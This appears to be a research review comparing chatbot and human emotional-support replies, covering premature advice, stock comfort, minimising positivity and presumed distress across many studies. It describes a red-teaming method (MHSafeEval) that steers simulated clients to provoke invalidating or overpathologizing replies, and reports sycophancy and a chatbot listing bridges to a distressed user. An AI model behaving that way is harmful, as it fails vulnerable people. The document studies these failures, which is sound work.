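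For comparison, Chiu and colleagues used 259 human conversations in motivational interviewing, which experts had already labelled as high or low quality. Therapists in the better conversations offered problem-solving less often than those in the worse ones (by 9.2 percentage points) and asked about clients' experiences more often (by 9.9 points). All four models offered more problem-solving than even the low-quality therapists:

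| Model | Problem-solving, against average therapists | Problem-solving, against low-quality therapists | Questions about experiences, against average therapists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +31.9 points | +27.3 points | −14.2 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +23.1 points | +18.5 points | −12.9 points |
| Llama 2 70B | +19.9 points | +15.3 points | no reliable drop |
| Llama 2 13B | +8.5 points | +3.9 points | −3.2 points |

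All four models reflected clients' emotions more often than the average therapist did, by 3.4 to 7.9 points. But when a client shared a negative emotion, GPT-4 offered problem-solving 18.1 points more often than the average therapist did.

Motivational interviewing is a strict standard for this comparison because it trains counsellors to hold back advice, and Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that other therapies define quality differently. Their classifier was also fairly inaccurate, with an average F1 score of 57.7% on therapists' behaviour (F1 penalises both missed and false labels). Still, it would have to be badly biased to produce a gap as large as GPT-4's.

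Revised instructions helped some models more than others. GPT-4's problem-solving fell from 47.6% of replies to 26.5%, and its questions about experiences rose from 29.9% to 57.0%. It still gave more advice than the low-quality therapists, whose rate works out at about 20%. GPT-3.5 Turbo asked more questions but hardly reduced its problem-solving (40.1% to 39.2%). The Llama models gave less advice but didn't ask more questions.

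Scholich, Barr and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025), had 17 licensed therapists reply by text to two invented clients. On 1 May 2024, they sent the same messages to seven chatbots, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and the companion apps Replika and Pi. One client was torn between his girlfriend and his family. The other described depression and social anxiety, and later suicidal thoughts. Two raters then labelled what each reply did:

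| Average per respondent | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to say more about something specific | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words | 393 | 1,415 |

The chatbots wrote more than three times as much as the therapists, which probably explains some of their extra suggestions. But they asked for detail about half as often, even though their longer replies had room for more questions. Because the clients' messages were scripted, the therapists never got answers to their questions. They might have given more advice if they had.

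The therapists also read conversations with ChatGPT, Pi and Replika, and liked much of the validation in them. All the therapists thought the chatbots gave a lot of advice. One pointed out that Pi couldn't tell whether the man had met his girlfriend last week or three years ago. Another said that advice to reason with his family would be useless in a traditional household where the father's word is final. The therapists knew the replies came from chatbots, which may have made them harsher, but the counts in the table don't depend on their opinions.

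The therapists objected when the chatbots told the man what to do about his family, but they thought instructions were essential for the suicidal client, and found the chatbots too vague. They said that they become directive when someone may be in danger, while the chatbots became less so. Only three of the seven chatbots gave a specific number to call.

### The usual shape of a reply

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* breaks supportive replies into ten "tactics", which makes it possible to see where the advice comes. Seven of them have a letter in the pattern that the researchers went on to find:

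| Letter | Tactic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
| P | Paraphrasing | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
| V | Validation | "You're not overreacting" |
| E | Empowerment | "You've got this" |
| R | Reappraisal | "This is temporary" |
| A | Advice | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| I | Information | "Migraines can be caused by stress" |
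| – | Self-disclosure | "I've had that happen to me before too" |
| – | Assistance | "Can I do anything to help?" |
| – | Questioning | "How are you feeling?" |

Each reply becomes a string of letters, with immediate repeats merged, so that three suggestions in a row count as one A. The basic pattern is:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

The caret marks the start of the reply. Square brackets match any one of the letters inside them, a plus sign means one or more of the item before it, and a question mark makes the item before it optional. A matching reply may open with an expression of emotion. It then paraphrases or validates, perhaps adds another expression of emotion or some encouragement, and moves on to advice, information or more paraphrasing. The longest version of the pattern adds `[VXER]+[AIP]+` twice, and each addition is a return to comfort or reframing followed by more advice, information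 or paraphrasing.

One of the examples is a reply from GPT-4 Turbo to someone who flew into rages while gaming and had begun to hurt themselves. It opens like this:

| Words of the reply | Letter | Part of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm really sorry to hear that" | X | `X?` |
| "you're experiencing this intense rage and frustration" | P | `[PV]+` |
| "It's understandable to" | V | `[PV]+` |
| "feel passionate about something you enjoy" | P | `[PV]+` |
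| "but it's concerning that" | X | `[XE]?` |
| "it's leading to such extreme reactions and self-harm" | P | `[AIP]+` |

After some more validation, the reply lists six numbered strategies: time limits, mindfulness, exercise, positive self-talk, talking to someone and professional help. Most items give a suggestion (A) and then a reason for it (I). The advice under positive self-talk is to remember that "it's just a game", which the researchers label as reappraisal. The same words from a friend would clearly be minimising. The reply contains no questions, even about the self-harm.

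The researchers tested the pattern on two sets of replies. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 and 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field answered 101 Reddit posts. The longest version of the pattern matched 83% to 90% of each model's replies and 40% of the people's. In the second, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered 1,000 other posts, and the human replies were popular Reddit comments. The pattern matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6% of the comments.

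That last gap is partly due to how the pattern is defined. It has no letter for self-disclosure, so a comment that opens with the writer's own story can't match. About 68% of the Reddit commenters wrote about themselves, while in the first set the models never did. Even so, a pattern developed on one set of models fitted their successors strikingly well.

Replies that follow the pattern resemble Feng's recommended order of comfort, questions and advice, but without the questions. In the first set, 96% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies contained advice and 6% contained a question. The figures were 89% and 11% for Llama 3.1, and 99% and 1% for Qwen 2.5. The preprint gives Llama and Qwen identical figures for offers of help, so one model's figures may be a copying error. People with psychology training also gave advice in 89% of their replies, so the models weren't unusual in advising, at least in single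 replies to a post.

Advice was less common in the newer models' replies, at 55% for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 and 81% for Qwen3. The posts had also changed, so the drop may not mean that the models improved. Some of the new posts came from forums such as r/offmychest and r/confessions, where people often write to unburden themselves. The Reddit commenters also advised less than the earlier human writers, perhaps because the new posts invited less advice, although the two groups were different people writing for different reasons.

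The coding also changed, with people labelling the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelling the second. Claude identified advice fairly well when the researchers tested it on the first set (an F1 score of 0.84), so the change of coder probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Having the older models answer the newer posts would show how much of the drop came from the models.

### When someone wants comfort, and when they want help

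Counting how often replies give advice can't show whether anybody wanted it. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) introduce the Goal Displacement Benchmark, for which they wrote 230 short scenarios with a stated or intended goal for each person and collected replies from 18 models. The benchmark covers failures where a reply gives practical advice in place of comfort, or comfort in place of practical help.

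In 35 scenarios, the person wants only an emotional response. In one, a person is furious that a co-worker took credit for their idea, needs to vent and explicitly doesn't want advice. In the example of a bad reply, the supporter calls this frustrating, then suggests talking to the manager, documenting similar incidents and raising a formal concern. The rater scores the reply by imagining it without the suggestions, which leaves one sentence of comfort.

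Other scenarios combine distress with a practical problem. In one, someone newly diagnosed with type 1 diabetes is scared and doesn't know how to afford insulin without insurance. A bad reply offers several sentences of comfort and says "there are programs out there" without naming one. This time the rater deletes the comfort and finds almost nothing useful left.

Ariel and Laban scored every reply separately, without knowing which model had written it, on a scale from 0 to 3. A reply failed if their average was at least 2. These are the results for some of the models, as reported in October 2026:

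| Model | Advice in place of comfort | Comfort in place of help |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.3% | 53.8% |
| Nemotron | 37.1% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.9% | 20.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.4-mini never gave advice in place of comfort. DeepSeek-V3 did so fairly often, but it always gave practical help when someone needed it, so a model that is good at one task may be poor at the other. Llama 3 8B was poor at both.

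With only 35 scenarios for comfort, small differences between models mean little. GPT-5.4 failed twice and Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times. GPT-4o failed five times in 33 usable replies, so OpenAI's apparent improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is a difference of three replies. Ariel and Laban argue that the problem persists in the strongest models, citing an average failure rate of 8.2% across the seven they class as frontier. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two of the older models in that group, produced 13 of its 20 failures.

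The choice of scenarios may also have kept these rates down. The benchmark defines this group by emotional distress, but at least a dozen of the 35 messages share good news, such as a proposal, a place at medical school or a clear cancer scan. Few supporters would respond to such news with advice, so a set containing only troubles would be a harder test.

The benchmark has more evidence on the opposite failure, offering comfort instead of help, which it tests with 65 scenarios that combine distress and a practical problem. Across all 18 models, this happened in 3.0% of replies to the scenarios rated obvious and 19.3% of replies to those rated subtle, where a comforting but unhelpful answer would seem most plausible. Another 65 scenarios involve an unworkable plan without distress. GPT-4o-mini failed to confront the obstacle in 52.3% of these, while its successor GPT-5.4-mini always confronted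 it.

The scoring seems reasonably dependable. On a sample of 191 replies, two outside raters agreed well with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.79) and with Ariel and Laban's scores (0.82). Two AI judges agreed less well with the outside raters (0.49), so all the figures above are based on human scores.

The right answer still depends on what Ariel and Laban think the person wants. In an example from their scoring manual, someone who has just been fired has two months of savings and asks what to do first. The supporter recommends taking a day or two to process it, talking to someone trusted and getting some sleep. The reply fails badly because it skips urgent steps such as claiming unemployment benefit. The woman in the car, who had lost her job but asked nothing, might have welcomed the same reply.

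### Whole conversations

Both the template study and the Goal Displacement Benchmark use single replies, so neither can show whether a model would learn more before advising if it had the chance. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) tested conversations of up to ten messages from each side. Between June and August 2026, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2 each talked to the same seven simulated caregivers, all played by GPT-4.1. The caregivers had learned that day of a close relative's dementia and had nobody to support them, but they differed in personality and ways of coping.

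GPT-5.4 acted as the AI judge. It counted premature problem-solving, meaning solutions, advice or plans offered before the supporter had explored the situation. It also counted false reassurance, defined as premature or generic reassurance that dismisses the person's concerns. The first two columns are averages per conversation:

| Model | Premature problem-solving | False reassurance | Average words per reply | Words for each word from the caregiver |
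|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 313 | 1.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 354 | 1.88 |
| Mistral Medium | 4.29 | 0.14 | 587 | 3.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 276 | 1.79 |

Mistral Medium jumped to solutions 30 times across its seven conversations, compared with seven times for GPT-4.1 and five each for Claude and DeepSeek. All four models shared the failure of premature problem-solving, as Fonseca and colleagues say, but it was fairly mild in the three that averaged once or less per conversation and much worse in Mistral.

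Length was a more general problem. All the models wrote longer replies than the caregivers, and 89% of the models' replies exceeded 160 words. A person who has just had bad news may struggle to take in that much at once, even if the content is sensible.

The judge found no case where a model failed to acknowledge an emotion before moving on, which fits the usual template of comfort followed by advice. But a supporter can acknowledge that someone is frightened without finding out what frightens them. Mistral Medium made generic claims to understand the caregiver's feelings 2.7 times per conversation, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek made none.

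The models differed in how often they asked questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about four replies coded as questions for every one coded as a reflection, while Mistral Medium had no replies coded as questions in five of its seven conversations. Each reply could receive only one such code, so the judge may have missed questions at the end of long messages, but the difference between the models is large. It suggests that the near-absence of questions in the template study isn't typical of all language models.

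False reassurance appeared only three times in the 28 conversations. This is encouraging, but less certain than the results for advice. The judge had to recognise when a reply dismissed someone's concerns, which Kumar and colleagues had found AI judges do poorly, and nobody checked the counts against human ratings. The scenario may also have discouraged reassurance, since few supporters would tell a caregiver that dementia will turn out fine. Supporters have more reason to be hopeful about a job loss or a quarrel.

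The judge also estimated the simulated caregivers' distress from their first and last messages. Their negative feelings fell by 0.51 points on a five-point scale with Mistral Medium and by 0.23 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the model that gave the most premature advice didn't visibly leave them worse off. With seven caregivers, the differences between models could easily be due to chance. Fonseca and colleagues also point out that the simulated caregivers may just pick up the tone of the replies, without anything like relief.

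### Why the figures differ

Suppose a chatbot answers the woman in the car like this:

> I'm so sorry. After nine years, it took them ten minutes. Anyone would be shaken. It might help to write down what they said while you remember it.

In the template study, this counts as a reply with advice but no question. It would probably pass the Goal Displacement Benchmark, because deleting the last sentence would leave the comfort intact. Fonseca and colleagues' judge might count one case of premature problem-solving, since the chatbot hasn't asked her anything. A model that always replied this way could therefore correctly score 100% on the first measure, 0% on the second, and one or more cases per conversation on the third.

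The number of turns matters for a similar reason. A supporter who gets only one reply has a reason to put everything useful into it, as forum commenters do. In a conversation, the same supporter can ask a question first and advise later, when the advice is no longer premature. Rates of advice in single replies therefore tend to make models look worse than they might be in conversation, but people who send only one message will see only the first reply.

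The studies also used different kinds of support seekers, and none of these methods can show whether the person in trouble welcomed the advice. The Reddit posts came from real people, some of whom may have wanted advice, but nobody asked them what they thought of the models' replies. The clients in Scholich and colleagues' study followed a script regardless of the replies they received. Simulated caregivers can respond, but their responses are only another language model's prediction of what a caregiver would say.

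The instructions given to chatbots also affect the results. Chiu and colleagues asked them to act as therapists, and the template study asked for an empathic peer supporter who would write 100 to 150 words. Ariel and Laban gave no such instructions. Instructions may also partly explain why the simulated AI supporters in Kumar and colleagues' test scored so highly.

### What is known about newer models

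The most recent models in these five studies are Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their makers had released newer ones by December 2026. In single replies, these three seldom gave advice instead of comfort when the person wanted only comfort, and almost never did the reverse. They did better than GPT-4o and many smaller models, although the sample for comfort was small. Many companies use smaller models because they are cheaper, so people using an app may still get advice when they want comfort.

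It is less clear whether the newest models find out enough before giving advice. The Goal Displacement Benchmark doesn't count the questions models ask, and the whole-conversation study used older models, two of them from spring 2025. Its results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 suggest that a model can mostly avoid premature advice and still write far too much.

Researchers tested most of these models directly, without the instructions that companies add to their chatbots. A chatbot may also remember earlier conversations, including whether someone likes advice. Someone who uses one every day could therefore get noticeably more or less advice than the models gave in these tests.

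## Positivity, stock comfort and presumed distress in chatbot replies

A chatbot that gives no advice can still misjudge the person it replies to. Its reply may be too cheerful for the problem, offer comfort so general that it would suit anyone, or comfort someone who isn't upset.

### Positivity that minimises

*Incongruent Positivity* compares human and language-model replies to the same 745 Reddit posts. The researchers classed 379 posts from forums about stress and grief as severe, and 366 from forums about general advice and "situationships" (romances without a clear commitment) as mild. The human reply to each post was its highest-ranked comment. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, wrote the other.

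Two trained annotators labelled each reply without being told who had written it. They looked for three faults, and a reply could have more than one:

- Dismissive replies overlook the person's concern or imply that they are overreacting.
- Minimising replies play down the feeling with generic or oversimplified advice, such as "Everyone goes through this. Try drinking more water and walking daily."
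- Unrealistic replies offer impractical or idealised solutions, for example that someone who has failed a test three times need only believe in themselves.

| Label | People, mild | Llama, mild | People, severe | Llama, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | 11.9% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 15.4% |
| Minimising | 56.8% | 19.4% | 26.8% | 33.0% |
| Unrealistic | 20.0% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| None of these | 11.2% | 76.1% | 64.2% | 51.0% |

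These figures come from the paper's chart. The paper's text assigns some of them to different groups, but only the chart's version adds up to about 100% for each group.

Llama's replies were dismissive about twice as often as people's on the stress and grief forums, but far less often on the advice forums. When the annotators chose which reply gave more emotional relief, they picked Llama's 65.8% of the time and the person's 1.6% for mild posts. For severe posts, they picked the person's reply 50.1% of the time and Llama's 33.8%.

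People did poorly on the advice forums largely because the definition of minimising includes generic advice, which posters there have usually asked for. A brisk comment such as "Just text him and find out" might therefore count as minimising even if the poster found it useful. The researchers also acknowledge that they sorted posts by forum and not by how upset each person was, so some of the "mild" posters may have been more upset than some of the "severe" ones.

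The annotators agreed very closely about faults in replies to mild posts (a kappa of 0.88) but much less about faults in replies to severe ones (0.31), so the finding that the model was more dismissive about grief and stress depends on the less reliable labels. Llama 3.2 1B is also far smaller than the models behind the main chatbots, so these results, first reported in 2025, are poor evidence of how those chatbots behave.

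The annotators also recorded how each reply tried to present the trouble more positively. In mild cases, about half of the labels given to Llama's replies were for "impermanence", the message that the trouble will pass, compared with about one in seven of those given to people's replies. Yet the annotators found no fault with three-quarters of Llama's replies in these cases, so they must have accepted many that said the trouble would pass. Checking for the three faults may therefore miss much premature reassurance.

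In severe cases, people often mentioned a similar experience of their own. Such mentions made up about 32% of the labels for human replies and less than 1% of those for Llama's. This may help explain why the annotators found the human replies more comforting, though a story about the commenter's own bereavement would also have shown the annotators which reply came from a person.

### A program to detect it

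The researchers trained two language models, DeBERTa and MentalBERT, to detect misplaced positivity. They used 80% of the labelled replies for training and the rest for testing. Each model estimates the probability of every label separately, because one reply can have several faults. The program averages the two estimates and compares the result with a cut-off for each label. Rare faults can have a lower cut-off, since the program would otherwise seldom detect them.

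The combined program had an average F1 score of 0.52 across the four labels, compared with 0.17 for always choosing the most common label. On average, it found 72% of the replies that deserved a given label, but only 45% of the replies it gave that label deserved it. That may be accurate enough to pick out replies for a person to check, but not to measure how often a chatbot is dismissive.

The researchers nevertheless used the program to test whether emotional training examples reduce the problem. They trained two versions each of two larger models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, on replies from Sharma and colleagues' collection. One version learned from replies with no emotional reaction, and the other from replies that expressed some warmth or concern.

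Training on the warmer examples seemed to make minimising more common. After that training, the program labelled 62.1% of Mistral's replies to mild posts and 53.4% of Llama's replies to severe posts as minimising. After the models were trained on the unemotional examples, the program found no fault in 58.4% of Mistral's replies to mild posts and 54.2% of Llama's replies to severe posts.

One possible reason is that Sharma and colleagues' scheme gives "Everything will be fine" a point for emotional reaction. The warmer examples therefore probably included a fair amount of premature reassurance, which the models may have learned to copy. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the program is so inaccurate that the difference itself is uncertain.

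### Provoking an invalidating reply

In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) searched for the worst replies they could get from chatbots acting as counsellors, whereas Reddit comments show how a model replies to ordinary posts. *MHSafeEval* defines invalidation as ignoring or avoiding someone's concerns, failing to engage with empathy, or straying from the main issue, for instance by abruptly changing the subject.

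Their scheme also considers who starts the harm and how directly the chatbot takes part. In the table, the first two replies are to a client who feels lonely. The other two are to a client who is annoyed because a friend keeps talking about wanting to die.

| Chatbot's role | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | Dismisses the client's feelings | "Oh, stop exaggerating! You're such a drama queen!" |
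| Instigator | Prompts the client to play down their own feelings | "Everyone feels that way. Just get over it" |
| Facilitator | Reinforces a dismissal that the client started | "Some people are just too dramatic." |
| Enabler | Lets the client's dismissal pass | "I see anyway, have you eaten today?" |

Lee and colleagues rate invalidation on five levels of severity and count a reply as a failure from the second level up, which includes replies much milder than calling someone a drama queen. In one second-level example, a client feels stuck because nothing is going right, and the counsellor answers, "Most people go through difficult periods." A reply that briefly acknowledges a problem and goes straight to advice can also reach the second level, so this measure of invalidation overlaps with measures of premature advice.

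In each test, GPT-4o-mini plays a client and steers the conversation towards a particular kind of failure over as many as ten turns. The same model then judges the conversation. If it finds no failure, the program uses its comments to revise the client's approach and tries again, up to five times.

Lee and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The share of tests in which the first attempt produced invalidation ranged from 59% with MiniMax M2.5 to 87% with Claude Haiku 4.5. After the revisions, the range was 91% to 100%.

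These rates show that someone who keeps trying can nearly always get an invalidating reply from these models. They don't show how often such failures happen in everyday use, because even the first attempts came from a client designed to provoke them. Lee and colleagues report strong agreement between their judge and human annotators, but other AI judges have struggled to recognise dismissive replies in particular, so the figures for invalidation warrant more caution than those for obvious abuse.

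Long conversations made failures much easier to provoke. When Lee and colleagues left out the later turns, the success rate for provoking failures across the seven kinds of harm they studied fell from 98.0% to 16.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 91.6% to 14.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the drop occurs because a shorter conversation gives a model fewer chances to fail, but tests of single replies may still miss invalidation that appears only after several turns.

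### Comfort that would fit any message

A supporter could send "It's understandable that you feel this way" to the woman who lost her job, the man who missed a promotion or the woman whose sister hung up on her. The reply doesn't minimise their feelings, but none of them could tell from it whether the supporter had taken in what they wrote. "Nine years, and then ten minutes" would make sense to only one of them, and that person could tell that the supporter had taken in their message.

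Researchers had noticed by 2024 that models relied on stock phrases of comfort. In *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had language models play both therapists and clients. They drew the clients' problems, symptoms and personalities from 300 transcripts of counselling sessions. Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B played the therapists.

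The AI therapists used emotion words 1.27 to 2.16 times as often as the human therapists in the transcripts. Wang and colleagues thought the models overused phrases such as "It is understandable" and "That is really tough". Human therapists, especially in the better sessions, more often used words such as "what" and "if", which helped clients explore a feeling. The comparison covers emotion words in general, so it doesn't show how often the stock phrases appeared.

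The simulated clients rated their relationship with the AI therapists about as highly as the relationship in the human sessions, but they felt less positive about the AI sessions than about the better human sessions.

All four therapist models are now old. In *HEART*, published in February 2026, people and models wrote the next reply in 300 unfinished support conversations. A language model then labelled each reply with any of 15 strategies it used, such as validating an emotion, asking for clarification, offering hope or suggesting another perspective.

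The researchers measured variety by subtracting the percentage of replies that used a group's least common strategy from the percentage that used its most common one. The gap was 60.3 percentage points for people, 70.7 for Llama models, 75.6 for Gemini, 80.1 for GPT and 80.3 for Claude. The models relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while people spread their replies more evenly across the strategies.

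Some of this difference may come from the study's set-up. The researchers instructed the models to acknowledge feelings, which would push them towards the same few strategies, whereas the instructions to people emphasised a natural, speech-like tone. The human replies also came from 12 people. If some tended to ask questions and others to offer hope, their combined replies would be spread more evenly across strategies than each person's own, so the figures don't prove that each person was more flexible than each model.

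A narrow range isn't always a fault, either. If most people in these conversations wanted acknowledgement, a model that nearly always gave it would suit most of them. It would poorly suit those who wanted something else, and we can't tell from the gap how many there were.

### Why raters may still prefer the model

Despite this narrower range, the human raters in *HEART* preferred the models' replies overall. The paper attributes this partly to style, since the models were consistently polite and fluent while people were sometimes hesitant, blunt or tired. The raters also chose between single replies, so they did not experience the same sympathetic phrase being repeated at every turn of a conversation of their own.

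The result also depends on which human replies the models are compared with. The researchers ranked 18 sets of replies, 16 of them from models. A set made up of the best of three newly written human replies to each conversation came ninth. The original supporters were crowdworkers with brief training, and their replies came last. GPT-5 came first, followed by a model from Hippocratic AI, which employs some of the researchers.

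Some models' replies seem much better than stock comfort. For attunement, AI judges placed GPT-5 at the 91st percentile, the best human replies at the 51st and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the 34th. GPT-5's score suggests its replies often picked up details of the conversation, though the judges' bias towards generic warmth may have inflated the score.

Generic comfort may be least useful when the support seeker pushes back. In 20 of the conversations, a language model had rewritten the seeker's messages to make them angry or resistant to help. The models that replied tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked in other conversations, while people were more likely to acknowledge the frustration openly or set a limit. Models that had done better than the average person in ordinary conversations only matched the average in these, but 20 conversations are too few to be conclusive.

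### Comfort for distress nobody expressed

In early 2026, some people complained that ChatGPT was trying to calm them down when they were already calm. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* describes Reddit users who felt "infantilized" because the chatbot replied as if they were panicking when they only wanted information. Some cancelled their subscriptions. According to 9to5Mac, the formulaic replies had also inspired memes.

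The complaints concerned GPT-5.2 Instant, which OpenAI replaced on 3 March 2026. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the release note for its successor, acknowledges that the older model could seem overbearing or make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". OpenAI said it was cutting back on phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

Complaints can't show how common the problem was, since people who liked the phrases had little reason to post about them. The phrases probably annoyed people because telling someone to take a breath implies that they are agitated. Someone who isn't agitated must either ignore the remark or insist that they are calm, which can easily sound agitated. Linehan's account of invalidation includes telling people that they are wrong about their own experience, and a chatbot that attributes panic to a calm person comes close to doing that.

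Presuming distress is the opposite of minimising, because it treats a feeling as bigger than the person finds it. Lee and colleagues tested an extreme form called overpathologizing, in which the counsellor treats an ordinary feeling as an illness. In one example, a client says that small things have been setting them off lately, and the counsellor suggests the client might have a personality disorder. In seven of the eight models, overpathologizing was easier to provoke on the first attempt than invalidation.

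OpenAI illustrated the change of tone with the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". Both models gave long answers, which differed in some ways and not in others:

| | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." | Says that many people struggle with dating there, usually not "because there's something wrong with them" |
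| Later reassurance | "None of those mean you're unlovable." | "You might not be the problem" and "Not a personal failure" |
| Claims about the user | Lists possibilities, such as dating within too narrow a circle | Says the user tends to want depth and respect, and is "moving to New York soon" |
| Questions to the user | At the end | At the end |

OpenAI says the newer reply gets straight to the answer and omits the unhelpful statement that the user isn't broken. The new opening is less jarring because it reassures people in general instead of addressing the user. But it still responds to a fear of being at fault that the user hasn't mentioned, and the reply returns to that fear twice.

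The newer reply also presumes more about the user's life. It refers to New York and to how the user talks about relationships, but neither is in the question. These details may be accurate if the model could draw on earlier conversations, but OpenAI's example doesn't show any, and without them the model made the details up.

It's reasonable to suspect that the user is unhappy. "Why can't I find love" is a more personal question than "Where do people meet in San Francisco?", and someone who asks it may well feel at fault. A supporter could allow for this by first asking "What's been happening?", so that the user could describe a painful break-up or say that they were just curious. Both models asked about the user's experience only after explaining the city's dating scene, in six numbered points from GPT-5.2 and nine from GPT-5.3.

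One example chosen by OpenAI is weak evidence that the problem became less common. The company gives percentages for the reduction in factual errors, but none for the change in tone. The example also dates from March 2026, so it can't show how ChatGPT replies now.

The other tests in this section wouldn't settle the question, because they use either simulated clients or people who are already in trouble. Kumar and colleagues' Lend an Ear questions also don't cover whether a reply presumes distress, and an AI judge using them might credit "you're not broken" as validating emotions.

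A better test would be to send chatbots practical questions with no sign of distress, such as how much notice to give when resigning, and count how often the replies offer comfort. It would work best with questions from real people who had recorded how they felt at the time, because someone who asks only how to claim unemployment benefit may be calm, or may be frightened and welcome comfort.

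## Why chatbots reply this way, and what corrections change

The best way to find out why a chatbot gives advice too early, or soothes people who are already calm, would be to train copies of it in different ways and compare their replies. Few such experiments have been published, so most explanations rely on indirect evidence, such as which replies people prefer and what human supporters tend to write.

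### Ratings of single replies

Part of a chatbot's training rewards the replies people prefer when they compare two answers to the same message. This could easily discourage the chatbot from asking questions. "What happened?" is a good response to the woman whose sister hung up on her, but it looks unfinished next to four sympathetic sentences and a list of suggestions, and the rater never sees the conversation it would have started.

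That explanation is conjecture. The evidence that raters like complete answers comes mainly from comparisons in which the answers also differed in other ways. In the 2023 comparison by Ayers and colleagues, health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers to doctors' answers 78.6% of the time, and Quartz suggests that they were rewarding text that sounded caring and complete. But ChatGPT's longer answers may also have contained more useful information.

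Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested people's liking for agreement more directly in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They had 500 people try three unlabelled AIs: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the AI that agreed. Those people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging AI were more likely to praise its objectivity.

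This establishes the preference, but not that it shaped any particular chatbot. Studies that change the training give stronger evidence. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) cites one titled *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. That finding makes training a credible source of excessive agreement, although training for warmth differs from training on ratings.

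### Habits learned from people

Language models learn from human writing, and Feng and Magen found that people readily give advice. Validation is less common. In *I Understand How You Feel*, Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026) labelled by hand 2,938 replies from ESConv, a collection of emotional support conversations, and found that only 23% validated the other person's feelings. In a sample from Empathetic Dialogues, 42% did.

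Like such supporters, chatbots advise often, but unlike them, they also validate often. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) found that four models used phrases of empathy and validation more than 100 times as often as popular comments on a Reddit forum for relationship advice. Copying human writing may therefore explain some of the advice, but something else must explain the frequent empathy and validation.

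In 2024, Dongjin Kang and colleagues described a related problem, a bias in language models towards a few support strategies. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) says their work led to attempts to correct it. *HEART* found a similarly narrow range of strategies in newer models.

A model might favour reassurance because raters did or because its training examples did, so the bias describes the behaviour more than it explains it. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, traced the bias to models' limited knowledge of how to choose a strategy. A person who doesn't know what to say may fall back on "I'm so sorry", and a model may do something similar. Their remedy is further training that rewards a model both for choosing the right strategy and for how confident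 it is, depending on how well it knows that kind of situation.

### Caution about distress

Companies have good reason to make chatbots alert to distress. Quartz describes a test by Stanford researchers in which someone wrote that they had just lost their job, then asked about tall bridges in New York, and the chatbot listed some. A model trained to avoid such failures might detect distress where there is none, or soften all its replies.

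Nobody has isolated the effect of safety training either. Van Nuenen considers it a plausible cause of the models' cautious, therapeutic tone, along with the averaging of many kinds of text and the general design of AI assistants, but the study couldn't separate these. OpenAI's change of tone from GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant shows that a company can try to correct the problem, but it doesn't show what caused it.

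### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025 gives fairly good advice on attunement. When someone discusses their mental health, the model should acknowledge the feeling, help the person feel heard and explore what they are experiencing, rather than concentrate on "fixing" the problem. It should avoid dismissiveness, unrealistic reassurance and pretending to know what the person is going through.

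The same passage contains stock phrases of comfort, such as "It takes a lot of strength to reach out about this". OpenAI gives this as an example of how to reinforce positive behaviour, but it could follow almost any disclosure. A model that learned the phrase but not the reason for it would sound much like the chatbots people complained about, though it is unknown whether this happened.

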